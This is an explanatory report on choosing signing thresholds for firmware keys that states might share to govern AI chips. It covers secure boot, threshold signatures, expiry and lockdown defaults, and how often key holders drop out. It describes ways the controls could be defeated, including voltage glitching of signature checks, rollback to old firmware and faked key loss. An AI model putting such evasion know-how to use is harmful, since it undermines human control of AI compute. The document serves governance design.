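# Choosing the signing threshold for AI chip keys when key holders may disappear

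## What the keys control and what the threshold decides

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that large AI models need. Its firmware is the low-level code that starts the chip and controls how it operates. Whoever can change the firmware can slow the chip down, restrict it to a certain place or use, or remove a limit that someone else imposed. Manufacturers therefore protect firmware with digital signatures, and a protected chip runs only code that has a valid signature.

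Some researchers propose moving this power from the manufacturer to a group of states or other bodies. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the case for working through hardware is that frontier AI requires large amounts of computing power, so the chips offer a place to monitor and restrict what developers do. In a shared scheme, each member of the group is a holder and controls one share, which is either a signing key or a piece of a common key. A threshold of k of n means that any k of the n holders can together authorise new firmware, and a set of holders large enough to do so is a quorum. The two numbers determine how many holders an attacker must win over to control the chips and how many can disappear before nobody can update them.

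### How a chip checks its firmware

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner makes signatures with a private key, which is kept secret, and others check them with the public key. Nobody can feasibly derive the private key from the public one. To sign a firmware file, the owner first computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes greatly if even one bit of the file changes, and then signs the hash.

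The chip also needs a fixed reference for checking the public key. The factory provides one by writing a hash of the key into fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can be set once and never reset. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide describes the sequence for BlueField, a family of processors that handle networking and security in data centres. Code in read-only memory runs first. It fetches the public key from outside the chip, hashes it and compares the result with the value in the fuses. If the two match, it uses the key to check the first piece of loadable firmware, which then checks the next piece, and so on until the device is running. If any check fails, start-up halts or the device goes into a special state. NVIDIA signs the firmware on these processors, so the present rule is in effect 1-of-1, with the company as the only key holder. AI chips themselves have a similar check. The Linux kernel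 documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a small processor on NVIDIA's graphics chips that verifies a signature before it starts their firmware.

Signatures do not expire. If a maker signs version 4 and later fixes a security hole in it with version 5, version 4 still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and use the hole. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting* describes the usual solution, which is to keep a minimum version number in a fuse and block anything older at start-up. Caliptra, an open design by the industry group CHIPS Alliance for the security block of a data-centre chip, reserves 128 bits of fuses for that number and 384 bits for the hash of the manufacturer's public keys.

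All this makes a lost signing key very hard to replace. The maker can generate a new pair of keys in seconds, but the chips already sold contain the fingerprint of the old one. An instruction to trust the new key would be firmware, which the chips would accept only if it were signed with the lost key. Unless the hardware is opened or replaced, the remedy has to be in the chip before it leaves the factory. In NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, the fuse holds a single hash that covers 16 public keys, according to the company's *Secure Boot* instructions. The owner can sign with any of the 16, so losing one leaves spares, and can revoke any of the first 15 if it is stolen. The Open Compute Project, in which data-centre operators and suppliers agree on common hardware requirements, also requires that designs allow the verification key to be revoked or rotated.

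Jetson Thor effectively has a 1-of-16 signing threshold. The owner can still sign after losing 15 keys, but a thief who steals one can also sign, at least until the owner notices and revokes that key.

### The FlexHEG proposal and its update check

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for shared control, FlexHEG for short. It is the first of three reports that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. The design puts one or more AI chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor", which sits between the chips and the outside world. This processor can confirm claims about the chips' work, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without revealing the work itself. It can also enforce rules. For example, it might block very large training runs that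 lack a required safety test, or stop the chips from working outside an approved location. Under this plan, rival states that would never open their data centres to each other's inspectors could rely on the device instead.

Somebody has to write those rules. Petrie and colleagues leave the choice open, from the chip's owner alone up to a quorum of states. The second report, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prints the check that a guarantee processor could run before it accepts an update from such a group. It is a short function with four inputs:

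- the new firmware
- a list of signatures, each labelled with the name of its signer
- a table of authorised signers, with a public key for each
- the number k

The number n does not appear, because it is simply the length of the table.

The function first computes the hash of the firmware and creates an empty set for the names of holders whose signatures pass. It then goes through the list one signature at a time. It skips a signature if the name on it is missing from the table. It also skips one if the name is already in the set, so that no holder counts twice. Otherwise it looks up the holder's public key, tests the signature against the hash, and adds the name to the set if the signature passes. Once the set contains k names, the function returns "true" and stops. If the list runs out first, it returns "false" and the old firmware stays.

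The code adds a holder's name to the set only after a signature has passed, so an attacker who submits an invalid signature under that name cannot block the genuine one that comes later. As printed, the code does not check the version number, so old firmware with k genuine signatures would pass again. The device therefore needs the separate rollback protection that Petrie and Aarne discuss elsewhere in the report.

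For anyone choosing k, the most important feature of the function is that it counts only the signatures it receives, regardless of why others are missing. The chip therefore treats a government that has read the update and objects to it the same as a government in exile without its hardware or one whose vault has burned down.

Petrie and Aarne treat the published version as a starting point. Different kinds of update could have different thresholds, such as a supermajority of holders for a change to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing one setting within an agreed range. An update could also change the table of signers or k itself, as long as a quorum remains to sign it. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), has the factory write the first table of holders' public keys into the guarantee processor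 during assembly.

No threshold protects against an attacker who bypasses the signature check. In the common method, which Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker swaps the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, and an unprotected device accepts the false signature. The enclosure is meant to prevent such attacks, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available. Once a state finds it easier to break open its own chips than to obtain one more share, raising k adds no further restraint on that state. A higher k still protects everyone else, because a physical attack works only on devices within reach, while k shares work on every chip in the world at once.

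### Several signatures or one made jointly

The FlexHEG check is a multisignature, which means that each holder has its own complete key, and the chip stores n public keys and tests each signature separately. Engineers already have working designs of this type for ordinary electronics. *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority*, from the Embedded Online Conference, presents one in which the start-up code verifies several independent signatures before accepting an update, so a stolen laptop or one rogue developer cannot compromise every product in the field.

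A threshold signature is another way to enforce the same k-of-n rule. Each holder has a share of the private key, and the chip only checks one signature against one public key. The scheme builds on a method for dividing a secret that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Shamir's method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. For example, the secret number 7 can be shared under a 2-of-3 rule. The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 12 and wraps around, so 13 counts as 0 and 17 as 4. A randomly chosen slope, say 5, gives the line 7 + 5x, which equals the secret at x = 0. The three holders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, one each.

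| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| Second | 7 + 10 = 17 | 4 |
| Third | 7 + 15 = 22 | 9 |

If the second holder disappears, the first and third can still recover the secret by comparing their shares. Over two steps, the line goes from 12 to 9, a change of −3, which is 10 on this clock, or 5 per step. Going back one step from the first holder's 12 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

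The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 12, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 11, and so on through all 13 possibilities. These are all equally likely, so more computing power would not help. A 3-of-5 rule replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and gives each of the five holders one point. In general, a rule that requires k holders uses a curve of degree k − 1. Real keys use a clock with an astronomically large number of hours.

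To sign with this method alone, the holders must bring their shares together to rebuild the key, which exposes the whole key to whoever runs the computer. With a threshold signature, each holder instead uses its share to compute a partial signature, and k partial signatures combine into a valid one without anyone assembling the key. The holders can also create the shares jointly, so that no dealer sees the complete key at the start.

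Neither form is clearly better for chips. A multisignature records who signed, and Petrie and Aarne see some value in being able to prove which stakeholders approved which update. A standard threshold signature shows only that enough of them signed. Multisignatures also work with any signature scheme the chip can check, including the quantum-resistant ones that Petrie and Aarne prefer, while a threshold signature needs a special protocol for each scheme. However, a chip can check a threshold signature the same way it checks an ordinary one, so in principle threshold signatures could work on hardware that holds only one public key, as most current hardware does. The calculations for k and n are the same for both forms.

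### Capture and freeze

Computer scientists who design systems of cooperating machines distinguish safety from liveness, as Leslie Lamport did in 1977. Safety means that a certain bad thing never happens, and liveness means that a certain good thing eventually does. For firmware keys, safety means that nobody can produce a signature without proper authority, and liveness means that the holders can always produce a properly authorised signature in time.

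Capture is a safety failure in which a group that should not control the chips obtains k shares through collusion, coercion or theft. Freeze is a liveness failure in which fewer than k holders remain able and willing to sign, so nobody can authorise anything. A frozen chip's behaviour then depends on whether its firmware expires and what the chip still allows after expiry.

If five holders each have a key, a 5-of-5 rule forces a thief to rob all of them, but a single coup, burned vault or uncooperative government stops every update. A 1-of-5 rule still works after four holders disappear, but a thief who robs the most careless holder can rewrite the firmware of every chip. A 3-of-5 rule still works after two holders disappear and requires a thief to rob three.

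| Rule | Shares needed for capture | Absences or refusals that cause a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |

The last column is the blocking number, n − k + 1. In every row the threshold and the blocking number add up to six, one more than the number of holders, so with n fixed, raising the number of holders needed for capture by one lowers the number needed for freezing by one. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k as the votes a state needs for a veto. That is one too few, because if n − k holders are missing, the remaining k can still sign.) Adding holders can raise both figures. In a 5-of-9 scheme, either failure takes five holders, but the four newcomers also have to guard their shares, stay in existence and keep cooperating with the rest.

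A threshold below a majority also risks letting separate groups of holders sign rival versions of the firmware. Under 2-of-5, for example, two separate pairs could each sign a valid version. Any two signing groups under 3-of-5 share at least one holder, so rival versions require a holder willing to sign both.

Aarne and Petrie start with the arrangement in the top row, in which a small set of major states or blocs must all sign each rule change. They argue that under a k-of-n vote, a winning coalition could write a rule that throttles only the type of chip or model that one outvoted state relies on, and that no major state would accept that risk. They acknowledge that under unanimity the member least worried about risk decides how strict the rules can be, agreement comes slowly, and a state that refuses to sign can extract concessions from the rest. They also grant that a supermajority able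 to overrule a single state might be welcome where the fear is that one state will gather too much power.

The argument for unanimity is strong as long as every holder is present and bargaining, but much weaker once holders may cease to exist. If a government withholds its signature, the others can offer it what it wants in return for signing, but no offer can produce a signature from a lost key.

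People who control nuclear weapons faced the same conflict decades earlier. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want weapons that always work when they give a proper order and never work otherwise. Devices that serve one of these goals tend to hurt the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one who can't get the code because the capital has been destroyed.

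The parallel with nuclear command holds for the structure of the problem but not for who is in charge. A nuclear state has one chain of command, which can delegate authority in advance and revoke it. The holders of chip keys would have no commander above them, so the threshold alone would define "proper authority." Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chip would accept signatures from any three holders, even if they were colluding.

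The time allowed also depends on what the updates are for. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, wanted new policies to reach chips perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of a routine interval between updates. A holder whose ministry is out of contact for a week causes no trouble on the three-month schedule, but would miss about a thousand updates in a row on the ten-minute one. The same k can therefore be workable for routine maintenance and unworkable for emergencies, which is a good reason to adopt Petrie and Aarne's suggestion of separate thresholds for separate kinds of update.

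### What exists in late 2026

The components at the two ends of the scheme are ordinary technology. Chips that store key fingerprints and version numbers in fuses are on sale, and cryptographers have known how to split signing power for decades. The parts that would connect the two are still missing. Dalrymple divided the FlexHEG design into six smaller problems and said that not all of them had complete solutions. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that a first deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts proved straightforward to fit to existing hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to build the parts into their chips. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers describe the mechanisms for checking AI agreements as varying in maturity and call for further research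 and testing.

As of early December 2026, no state has announced that it will share signing keys for AI chips with another. The closest diplomatic steps have been between the United States and China. In September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention control of chips. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should make the major decisions in military AI, but neither side explained how that would work, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

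States may also decide that they do not need shared keys. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some international agreements, while others would need heavy investment. If an agreement relies only on verification and leaves enforcement to ordinary diplomacy, its members do not need a joint power to rewrite firmware. The case for shared keys is strongest where states want rules that even a powerful member cannot quietly abandon.

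Legislators are working on control by one state. The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them illegally. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) noted on 18 November that Congress was negotiating the Act as part of the annual defence bill. Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could build the location tracking it calls for, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other American proposals would require "kill switches" for AI systems, and some would let officials order their use. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists disconnecting a single chip as one way to build such a switch.

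Dalrymple wanted the mechanism to include "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one government or a few could start it and others could join later without a new generation of hardware. The first threshold might well be 1-of-1, in which case the state with the only key would have to sign the update that ends its sole control.

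## Decide what chips do when signatures stop

During a freeze, no new signatures arrive, and the chips follow instructions their designers wrote years earlier. If the chips keep running on their last firmware, their owners may not notice the freeze for months. If they shut down when the firmware expires, a freeze can close every data centre that uses them within a few weeks. A group therefore has to choose this default before it chooses k. Until it does, nobody can estimate how much harm a freeze would do, or judge how much risk of capture is worth accepting to avoid one.

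No scheme with shared keys has tested a default for what chips do when signatures stop. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no prototype of multiparty control over AI training runs and listed how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question. The evidence comes from published designs and from products in which a single company holds the keys.

### Why permissions expire

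The simplest way to distribute firmware is to publish signed updates and let operators install them when they like. Petrie and Aarne consider this enough if a chip only has to report which rules it runs. It isn't enough if the rules are supposed to be binding, because an operator who dislikes a new rule can skip the update.

A chip's owner controls what reaches the device and can block a command to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. But the chip then stops whenever renewals stop, whatever the reason.

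Two permissions can run out this way. The firmware can have an update lifetime, which an onboard clock measures. The chip may also need an operating licence, a signed message that lets it work for a limited time or amount of computation. The same key holders might sign both, or leave licences to national governments.

Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month for the first firmware versions, so that fixes spread quickly, and longer ones once the code is stable. If AI began to change very fast, lifetimes might have to shrink again. A long lifetime lets operators put off new rules, but it also gives the key holders more time to recover from a freeze.

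That grace period is only the time left on the current version. Suppose the holders sign a three-month version every three months. If the quorum collapses, the chips have between a day and almost three months left, depending on how recently the holders renewed, with an average of about six and a half weeks. The holders can guarantee a minimum by renewing early. For example, signing a six-month version every three months always leaves at least three months, but then an operator could ignore an emergency rule for almost six months instead of three.

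Operating licences usually have much shorter lives. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small circuits, each of which blocks an essential operation unless it has a recent licence. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. Each licence is issued for a fresh random number from one circuit, which makes it hard to save licences for later. The chip's remaining licensed time also resets to zero whenever it powers on, so during a signing freeze a power cut could stop a chip whose licence had days left.

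An earlier design tolerates interruptions in signing better. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives an example licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. Owners could stockpile these licences and keep their chips running after approvals stopped. Petrie counts this as a weakness because it weakens a deliberate halt, but the stockpile would be useful if approvals stopped by accident.

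If one quorum signs both firmware and licences, the licences expire first, so a long firmware lifetime gives no protection. A group that wants a three-month grace period needs to apply it to every signature the chip requires.

### Run on with the last firmware

Windows computers have a similar default. They check their start-up code against certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer without the replacements still starts normally and installs ordinary updates, but it no longer receives fixes for the start-up process, so it becomes less secure as attackers find new flaws. Microsoft could sign new certificates and send them to most machines automatically, but a group with too few remaining key holders to sign could not do the same.

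For AI chips under this default, a week without a quorum would usually pass unnoticed. After three months, the chips would have missed one routine update. Any security holes researchers had found in the meantime would remain open, and any new rules would remain unsigned. Operating licences would have to be permanent or not exist, since an expired licence would stop the chip, which the default is meant to prevent.

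After two years without signatures, the chips would have missed eight quarterly updates, and an attacker could use every flaw made public since the last one. The rules would still be in the firmware, but owners who knew how could get around them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that an AI chip stays in use for about three years, so a two-year freeze would cover most of its working life.

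The rules would also weaken even if nobody attacked them. Many proposals limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, and Ansari points out that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. A limit low enough to prevent the training of dangerous models at the start of a freeze might be too high by the end.

In return, letting chips keep running when signatures stop limits what a group could do with captured key shares. Aarne and Petrie note that if nobody has to install updates, the rules can only loosen, because users accept only updates that give them more options. A group that captured k shares could offer unrestricted firmware to anyone who wanted it, but could not shut down a data centre whose owner declined the update.

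### Lock down at expiry

In the basic FlexHEG configuration, a device locks down if its owner has not installed a new version before the old one expires. After a week without a quorum, most chips would still work, unless they needed licences that lasted only days. After three months, all chips on three-month firmware would have stopped. While stopped, they would need no patches and could not break any rules. If a quorum returned, it could restart them by signing a new version, as long as the chips can still check updates during lockdown.

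After two years of lockdown, the chips would have lost most of their value, and their owners would have had time to look for ways to get around the lock. A state can probably break the lock on its own chips, and would have a strong motive to try if its data centres had stood idle for two years. Lockdown therefore protects the rules well during a short freeze but becomes less reliable as the freeze goes on.

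Lockdown may be permanent if the keys are lost. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every licensing key would disable the chips for good, because the public keys in that design are part of the circuit and can't be replaced. The proposed remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several places, inside certified security hardware with strict physical access controls. Each backup makes loss less likely but must also be guarded.

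Chips can lock down in stages. NVIDIA sells software that divides a graphics chip among several virtual machines, and an unlicensed machine starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, according to NVIDIA, the software caps the frame rate at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, the company's platform for general computing on graphics chips. After 24 hours, the cap falls to three frames per second and CUDA stops working. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* adds that the restrictions lift once the machine obtains a licence. A day may be enough for a customer to fix a misconfigured licence server, but a group of states that had lost its quorum would need weeks or months to restore it.

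Others have proposed a similar softening for AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes restricting a chip's capabilities after a missed check-in so that operations can continue. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, a one-month training run would take more than eight years. But an owner of 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000, while a laboratory with eight would have less than a tenth of one.

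### Fall back to a baseline ruleset

A baseline ruleset restricts what the chips may do after expiry, not how fast they do it. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it guarantees owners some computation that no authority can take away. They suggest that chips in small clusters with a narrow connection to the outside could run anything. Larger clusters could run only workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular AI model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

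With three-month firmware, a week-long freeze would again change little. After three months, large training runs would stop, but small clusters and approved models would keep running. Work within the baseline would need no operating licence, and nobody could issue licences for anything else. Petrie and colleagues imagine a scenario where most chips that serve finished models always stay on the baseline. A freeze would barely affect those chips.

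If adding models to the approved list required the missing quorum, the list would be two years out of date after two years. Letting individual states approve workloads would avoid this delay, but Petrie and colleagues warn that states could then grant themselves exceptions to the international rules. Approval is also permanent, even though people may discover a model's dangers long after its release.

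The most serious problem is that nobody can reliably repair the baseline. If holders could withdraw or replace it at will, it would guarantee nothing. Petrie and Aarne call it a major downside that a patch for a vulnerability in the fallback version reaches only the users who choose to install it. Suppose a bug let one large cluster pass itself off as many small ones. An owner could exploit it by declining the next update and waiting for the current version to expire. This would work while every holder was still signing, so the bug would weaken the scheme even if no freeze ever happened.

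The baseline level is also hard to set. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline leaves the holders little to govern, while a very low one is almost the same as none. Aarne and Petrie expect a full baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early devices and think it might come later. A fixed slowdown would probably take less code and so have fewer places for bugs, but it would have the uneven effects of the 1% scheme. Designers of the first generation of chips may therefore have to choose between letting them keep running, locking them down and slowing them by a fixed amount.

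### Extend the old version without changing the rules

Aarne and Petrie use the word "approver" for a key holder who must sign every rule change. All approvers must sign new firmware, which expires after a set period, such as three months. If negotiations fail, a smaller fraction of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current version.

They require unanimity for new rules so that no coalition can turn the chips against a member, and they set lifetimes so that everyone has to adopt what the approvers agree on. They also considered letting owners prove which version they run and retaliating against those who fall behind, but an owner could show inspectors the new version and then secretly reinstall the old one. Even if the chips blocked such rollbacks, a state could delay its own installation until its rivals had updated, and then be the only one able to break the new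 rules.

Lifetimes let any approver with a veto hold every device hostage, because its refusal to sign locks them all down at expiry. In the worst case Aarne and Petrie describe, an approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Extensions weaken that threat, because the other approvers can keep the current version valid without the one that refuses. They also make cheating possible. Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules after learning of a new danger, and one signature is enough for an extension. An approver could sign the new rules in public, secretly extend the old version, and use it in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed.

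Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which a group could combine:

- **Require more signatures for an extension.** A lone cheat could then do nothing, but a few approvers could again hold the system hostage. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could block the extension and make demands of the third.
- **Make chips prove which version they run.** With rollback protection, a chip that had proved it was up to date could not return to the old rules. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre.
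- **Keep each signing key inside a guarantee processor.** The processor would number everything it signed and would not sign two versions or extensions that conflicted. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

They also consider keeping the veto, on the view that AI development with global consequences should require every major party's consent. This would be easier to accept if a veto stopped only research chips and left chips that run finished models on the baseline.

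Ordinary software distribution already uses different lifetimes for different signatures. The Update Framework is an open design for signing software updates, and its *Roles and metadata* requires an expiry date in every signed metadata file so that devices can detect stale ones. In the example settings in Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files*, the timestamp file expires after ten days and the root file, which lists the trusted keys, after 26 weeks. A chip scheme could apply the same principle by making the routine signature easy to produce and reserving the signature that changes the rules or the signers for rarer occasions.

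### When an approver has vanished

All of this assumes that every approver can still sign. If changes require unanimity and one approver permanently loses its key, the rules can never change again. The remaining approvers cannot even remove the missing one from the list of signers, because that also requires every signature.

Suppose all five approvers must sign new firmware, but a majority can extend the firmware already in use. If one approver vanishes, the other four can keep the chips running by signing an extension every three months, but each extension only renews the same code. If someone then finds a serious hole in that code, the four cannot install a fix, even if they agree on one within a day. They must either extend firmware that attackers know how to defeat or let it expire, which locks down every chip.

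If two more approvers disappear, the remaining two cannot sign an extension either, and the chips lock down when the current extension expires. This arrangement has a blocking number of one for new firmware and three for extensions. Allowing any single approver to sign extensions would keep the chips running after four losses, but it would also let a thief with one key keep obsolete rules in force.

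A separate, lower threshold for security patches would let four approvers sign any rule, because a chip cannot verify that new code only repairs a fault. The smaller majority that Petrie and Aarne suggest for settings is safer, because the chip can check that a number stays within its range. This helps when the problem is a badly chosen limit, but fixing most security holes requires new code.

The majority extension was meant to handle disagreement, and it does that well. If an approver is permanently lost, the extension only gives the others more time, which helps only if they can use it to restore the missing signature or replace the approver. A scheme that requires unanimity for all code needs a way to do one or the other in place before the first chip leaves the factory.

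### Refusal disguised as loss

The other key holders may be no better than the chip at telling a lost key from a refusal to sign. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a holder did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key. Proving a loss is even harder, since the holder would have to show that no other copy exists. Good backups add to the difficulty because they create more places where a copy might be.

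A holder therefore has reason to fake the loss of its key or to hide a real loss. A state that wanted to freeze the rules could report an accident, such as a vault fire, to get sympathy and offers of help instead of the pressure and retaliation that an open refusal would bring. It could then wait while its rivals' firmware aged, and "find" a backup when the terms suited it. A state that really had lost its key might hide the fact, because the others would stop making concessions if they knew it could no longer sign.

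Aarne and Petrie describe a similar trick with hardware, the missing chips problem. A government could claim that some of its chips had disappeared and then use them in secret. The other parties could regain some confidence if the authorities verifiably denied those chips operating licences, because the chips would then be useless wherever they were. There is no such remedy for a supposedly lost key while it remains on the list of signers, because its holder can use it again at any time. Missed check-ins cannot show why a holder is silent.

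The default determines how much a false report of loss can achieve. Under lockdown, it can stop other states' chips within months. If the chips keep running, it only delays patches and new rules. With a baseline, it puts large training runs at risk but spares everyday use. The default also affects how high k can be. A group whose chips keep running can accept a fairly high threshold, because it has months to repair the quorum before the damage becomes serious. A group that chooses lockdown needs a lower threshold for renewals, a longer grace period, or both.

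| Default | Cost of a freeze | Cost of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Run on with the last firmware | Low at first, then rising as holes stay open and rules go out of date | Captors can free willing owners from the rules but cannot force new ones on the rest |
| Lock down at expiry | Every chip stops when its firmware or licence runs out, perhaps for good | Captors can rewrite the rules and shut down owners who do not accept them |
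| Lock down, with extension by a majority | Chips keep running on code that nobody can patch, and stop if the majority is lost too | Captors with a majority can keep old rules alive or block extensions, but need every key to write new rules |
| Fall back to a baseline ruleset | Large training runs stop, while small clusters and approved workloads continue on code that nobody can reliably repair | Captors can loosen the rules for willing owners, but those who decline keep the baseline |

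## Estimate how often states and their keys drop out

Once a group has decided what its chips do in a freeze, it needs to estimate how often key holders will disappear. No rival states are known to have shared chip keys, so nobody has been able to count how often this happens. The nearest evidence comes from states that left organisations, fell to coups or lost wars, and from the kinds of devices and people that would look after the keys.

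### Four ways a share can go missing

| What happens | Example | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | A fire destroys every copy of the key | Only with a recovery share, or if enough other holders remain to authorise a replacement |
| Temporary silence | A government flees its capital and cannot reach the vault for weeks | Yes, once the holder regains access |
| Refusal or withdrawal | A state withholds its signature or leaves the scheme | Often, through bargaining or a change of government |
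| Two claimants | Rival governments both say the share is theirs | Yes, but a settlement can take decades |

To estimate how much of the time a holder will be temporarily absent, a planner needs both the yearly chance that it leaves and the average length of its absence. If a holder has a 1% chance each year of walking out, and stays away for five years on average, it is missing about 5% of the time. Permanent losses accumulate, so at 1% a year, almost 10% of holders will have lost their shares after ten years unless someone replaces them.

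### Withdrawals and refusals

States seldom leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals worldwide between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and found no recent increase. They included only bodies with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. In a summary of the same data for the website Good Authority, they put withdrawals at 2% of country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year.

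That 2% is the chance that a state leaves at least one organisation, and most states belong to dozens. If a typical state has 40 memberships, its chance of leaving a particular one is about 0.05% a year. The rate for treaties is somewhat higher. Between 1945 and 2004, states filed 1,547 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, compared with 32,021 ratifications. In most five-year periods, exits were between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications up to that time, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year for each commitment.

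The states likely to hold chip keys may leave organisations at a different rate from states in general. The United States had left 18 formal organisations before 2026, according to Good Authority. If it belonged to 60 on average over the century or so since its first exit in 1919, it left about 0.3% of them a year, several times the general rate. Using a looser definition, the *ExitUS Dataset* lists over 160 occasions since 1945, about two a year, on which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organisation.

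On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. For the UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows, so a state can stop taking part without formally leaving. Only six of the 66 count as formal organisations under the political scientists' definition. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations, so the order will end nearly 7% of those memberships if all six exits take effect. In September, the United States also gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group. Only Russia and Belarus had left it before, as Lee reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

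For important commitments, 7% is probably too high a rate to expect in future. Good Authority points out that the United States is staying in the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank, where it has a lot of power, and that organisations with more authority do not lose members more often. A state might value its seat in a group that controls AI chips at least as much as the United States values these memberships.

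Arms control is a closer comparison, because there the likely key holders have accepted limits on something they consider vital. This estimate uses the American and Russian record in nine major treaties: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START I, New START, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, Open Skies, and the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The two states have spent a total of about 540 treaty-years in them, where a treaty-year is one state's participation in one treaty for one year. They withdrew or suspended participation six times, or about 1% a year, not counting suspensions that only responded to the other side's exit. All six exits came after 2001, and the rate since then is about 2%.

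Most organisations require six months to a year of notice before a state leaves, and about half of the states that withdraw later return, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. But the absences can be long. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. Its next exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. An American key holder with the same record would have been absent for more than half of the time since it first left. Many chips, which last roughly three years, would reach the end of their lives before the holder came back.

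Counts of withdrawals also miss states that stay and obstruct. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that about 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out, and they see most exits as an extreme form of bargaining. In 2018, the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its departure before the notice period ended. A key holder that withheld its signature as a bargaining tactic would not appear in a dataset of withdrawals either, but the group would be one signature short for months.

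Obstruction by one state can disable a shared body even if no state leaves, as happened at the World Trade Organization. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats and needs three members for each case. Every appointment requires consensus among the WTO's member states, and from 2017 the United States blocked all new ones. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended a year later. A 3-of-7 body can still work with four seats empty, but this one lost more than that because one state could block every replacement as terms ended.

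### Sanctions on a willing holder

Sanctions can remove a key holder that wants to stay. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a lead developer of the Linux kernel, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the project's list of maintainers, the people responsible for particular parts of the code. He cited compliance requirements, and another senior developer explained that the issue was US sanctions on the maintainers' employers. The maintainers had not lost their credentials or refused to work, and they could return if they supplied the right documents.

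A chip would be less strict than the Linux project, because it would accept a sanctioned state's signature as long as the state's public key remained in its table. The state could publish the signature for anyone to use. But a company might break the law by helping the state sign, for example by sending it a draft of the firmware, repairing its signing device or hosting its officials at a signing ceremony.

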